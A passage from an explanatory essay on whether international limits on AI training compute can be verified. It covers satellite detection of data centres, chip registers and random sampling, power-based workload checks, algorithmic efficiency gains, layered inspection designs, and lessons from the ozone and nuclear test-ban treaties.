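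Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the test they cite, a computer program identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. One test with four small sites is weak evidence for a precise limit, but the physical reason for a limit is sound. Hospital-sized chillers are common, whereas a cooling tower beside a building of 2,000 square metres is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, they conclude that outsiders cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

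### Counting chips instead of finding buildings

Secret production is a smaller problem for chips than it was for CFC-11. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that could see these companies' records would know roughly how many AI chips existed.

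The next step is to find out where they went:

Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips that inspectors can locate

Public information allows only a rough version of this sum. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million. At 1.4 kilowatts each, a million chips would draw 1,400 megawatts and could fill ten secret data centres of 100,000 chips each. Analysts may also not know which buildings house the traced chips, even when they know who owns them.

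The remainder is also sensitive to small errors. If the true number of chips made was 5 per cent higher than 20.2 million, another million would be missing. Scientists had the same difficulty when they estimated the CFC-11 in old foam by subtracting emissions from production.

Chip accounting resembles the ozone treaty's comparison of exports with imports more than its comparison of reports with atmospheric measurements. A chipmaker's sales figures, customs forms and the buyer's declaration may agree because they all leave out the same shipment. Scientists had a separate measurement of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, which included gas nobody had declared, but no instrument measures the number of AI chips running in the world.

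Inspectors could supply some of that independence by counting chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide register of chip production and sales, along with a record of each chip's movements, owner and declared use. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could not do this with a gas, because molecules have no serial numbers. If a company has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, an inspector who asks to see 300, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

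However, the sample includes only registered chips. Owners bought millions before any register existed, and inspectors would have to find those some other way. Smuggling is also hard to stop. Inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, but a chip in a suitcase emits nothing distinctive.

Despite these gaps, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats satellite searches as a job for national intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues use satellite images only to supplement stronger checks. They have good reason to put more weight on tracking chips, because a group that splits its chips among a hundred small buildings may escape satellite detection but still has to obtain the same number of chips.

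### What the hardware does not show

Locating chips does not show how they are used, because operators can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve users of an existing one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies slow AI progress by moving computing capacity from research to other uses. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. The buildings and chips would stay the same, so a satellite could not show whether the company had kept its promise. Dean and Larsen would rely on company logs. They argue that basic reporting is too easy to manipulate, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

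Electrical sensors next to the chips can reveal more than a utility's meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether inspectors can use the current flowing into a chip to distinguish training from the serving an operator has declared. The method works best when inspectors have a genuine recording of the declared work to compare it with.

Measuring the total amount of computation is harder. Kimpson and colleagues show that even a perfect power meter sets only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide, because the energy used per operation varies and the operator has some control over it. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work. Both methods require equipment inside the data centre, so neither works without the operator's consent.

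Electrical measurements do not identify an AI model or show what it can do. To learn that, inspectors need access to the model or to trustworthy records of how the company trained it.

The user of the chips may also be in another country. Companies such as Amazon and Oracle rent computing capacity to AI developers, and Epoch says the terms for a particular data centre are often secret. If country A rents chips in country B, images and electricity records show activity only in B. The ozone treaty has a similar problem when one country makes a gas and another releases it, but someone has to ship the gas, whereas a customer can rent chips over the internet. Investigators would need the cloud company's contracts or logs to find out who was using the chips.

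Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. Ten data centres with 10,000 chips each would have the capacity of one with 100,000, but each would draw only 14 megawatts. Coordinating them over long distances may waste some of that capacity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the loss will be small, so that its proposals would still work if it is.

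### More capability from the same computation

A tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage to ozone today as it did in 1987. The relationship between computation and AI capability is much less stable, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, it will take 12,500 chips after three years. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the power demand falls from 140 megawatts to 17.5. If chips also improve to the 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Epoch projects for Omaha, demand falls to 5.5 megawatts, below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. The halving time is an assumption, but a slower rate would only delay the problem.

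A treaty could lower its limit as algorithms improved, but more groups could then exceed it, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an argument that efficient models have already made the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations "structurally obsolete" as a measure of serious risk. It also cites a warning that lowering such limits far enough to catch small dangerous systems would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

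Governments could try to restrict the research that produces better algorithms, but this research leaves even less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. But some ideas fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect, before they can use an idea in a leading model.

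Baker and colleagues accept that governments cannot enforce a fixed limit on computation or capability forever. They argue that verification could still give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before similar ones become widespread.

### Could several checks together be enough?

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early design that combined several checks. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced them, and governments would monitor chip sales to stop anyone building up a large untracked stock. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapted inventories, cameras and inspections from nuclear agreements and concluded that such a system could be highly reliable.

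Baker and colleagues developed this approach further by describing six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Inspectors have to show both that declared computing follows the rules and that no large amount is undeclared. Each layer could eventually check for both, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

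If a secret project had a 40 per cent chance of escaping each of three independent checks, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of escaping all three. But the checks might share weaknesses. A government that used a small, closely watched team would make whistleblowing, interviews and spying less effective at the same time. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret today. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about such a project.

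Harack and colleagues are also optimistic, but they conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing with today's systems. They think it would be possible after about five years of serious effort. Under their proposal, equipment in a company's data centre would produce a short code from its data, like a fingerprint. The company would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both governments had inspected and guarded. The data would have to match the code, so the company could not substitute different data. The computers there would then test whether the company had followed the rules and release only the result, so the inspectors would not see the company's secrets.

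Parts of this technology exist. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran tests on each other's private data without revealing it, but warns that the commercial technology behind such trials was not designed to resist a determined attack by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues add that lone researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most of the mechanisms suited to treaties still need research or are speculative, while the ones that are ready are of limited use for a treaty.

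Koopmanschap and Barten identify hidden data centres as the weakest point of any such system. They expect that governments could control new chips and could monitor known sites or, in the worst case, switch them off. But if inspectors cannot find secret sites, they monitor only the computing that countries choose to show them. Baker and colleagues would reply that tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers can expose a project that satellites miss. That reply is good for a project with 100,000 chips but weak for one with 1,000 chips bought before tracking began.

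Both sides could be right about different agreements. A rule on training in the largest data centres might become verifiable if governments let inspectors in and paid for the technology. A limit of 10²⁴ operations, which 100 chips can reach in five months, looks unenforceable by any method now available. Getting governments to consent would be a problem even for the first kind of rule, because inspectors would need access to places far more sensitive than an air-monitoring station.

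In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology would settle whether countries are complying. Each additional check may expose military or commercial secrets, and protecting those secrets leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Better tools for analysing the evidence also reveal more secrets. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept any monitoring. Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could keep developing AI.

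Daley compares the choice with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect, and left out underground tests. Governments could take the same approach to AI by starting with the largest data centres and leaving out smaller ones until they had a way to find them.
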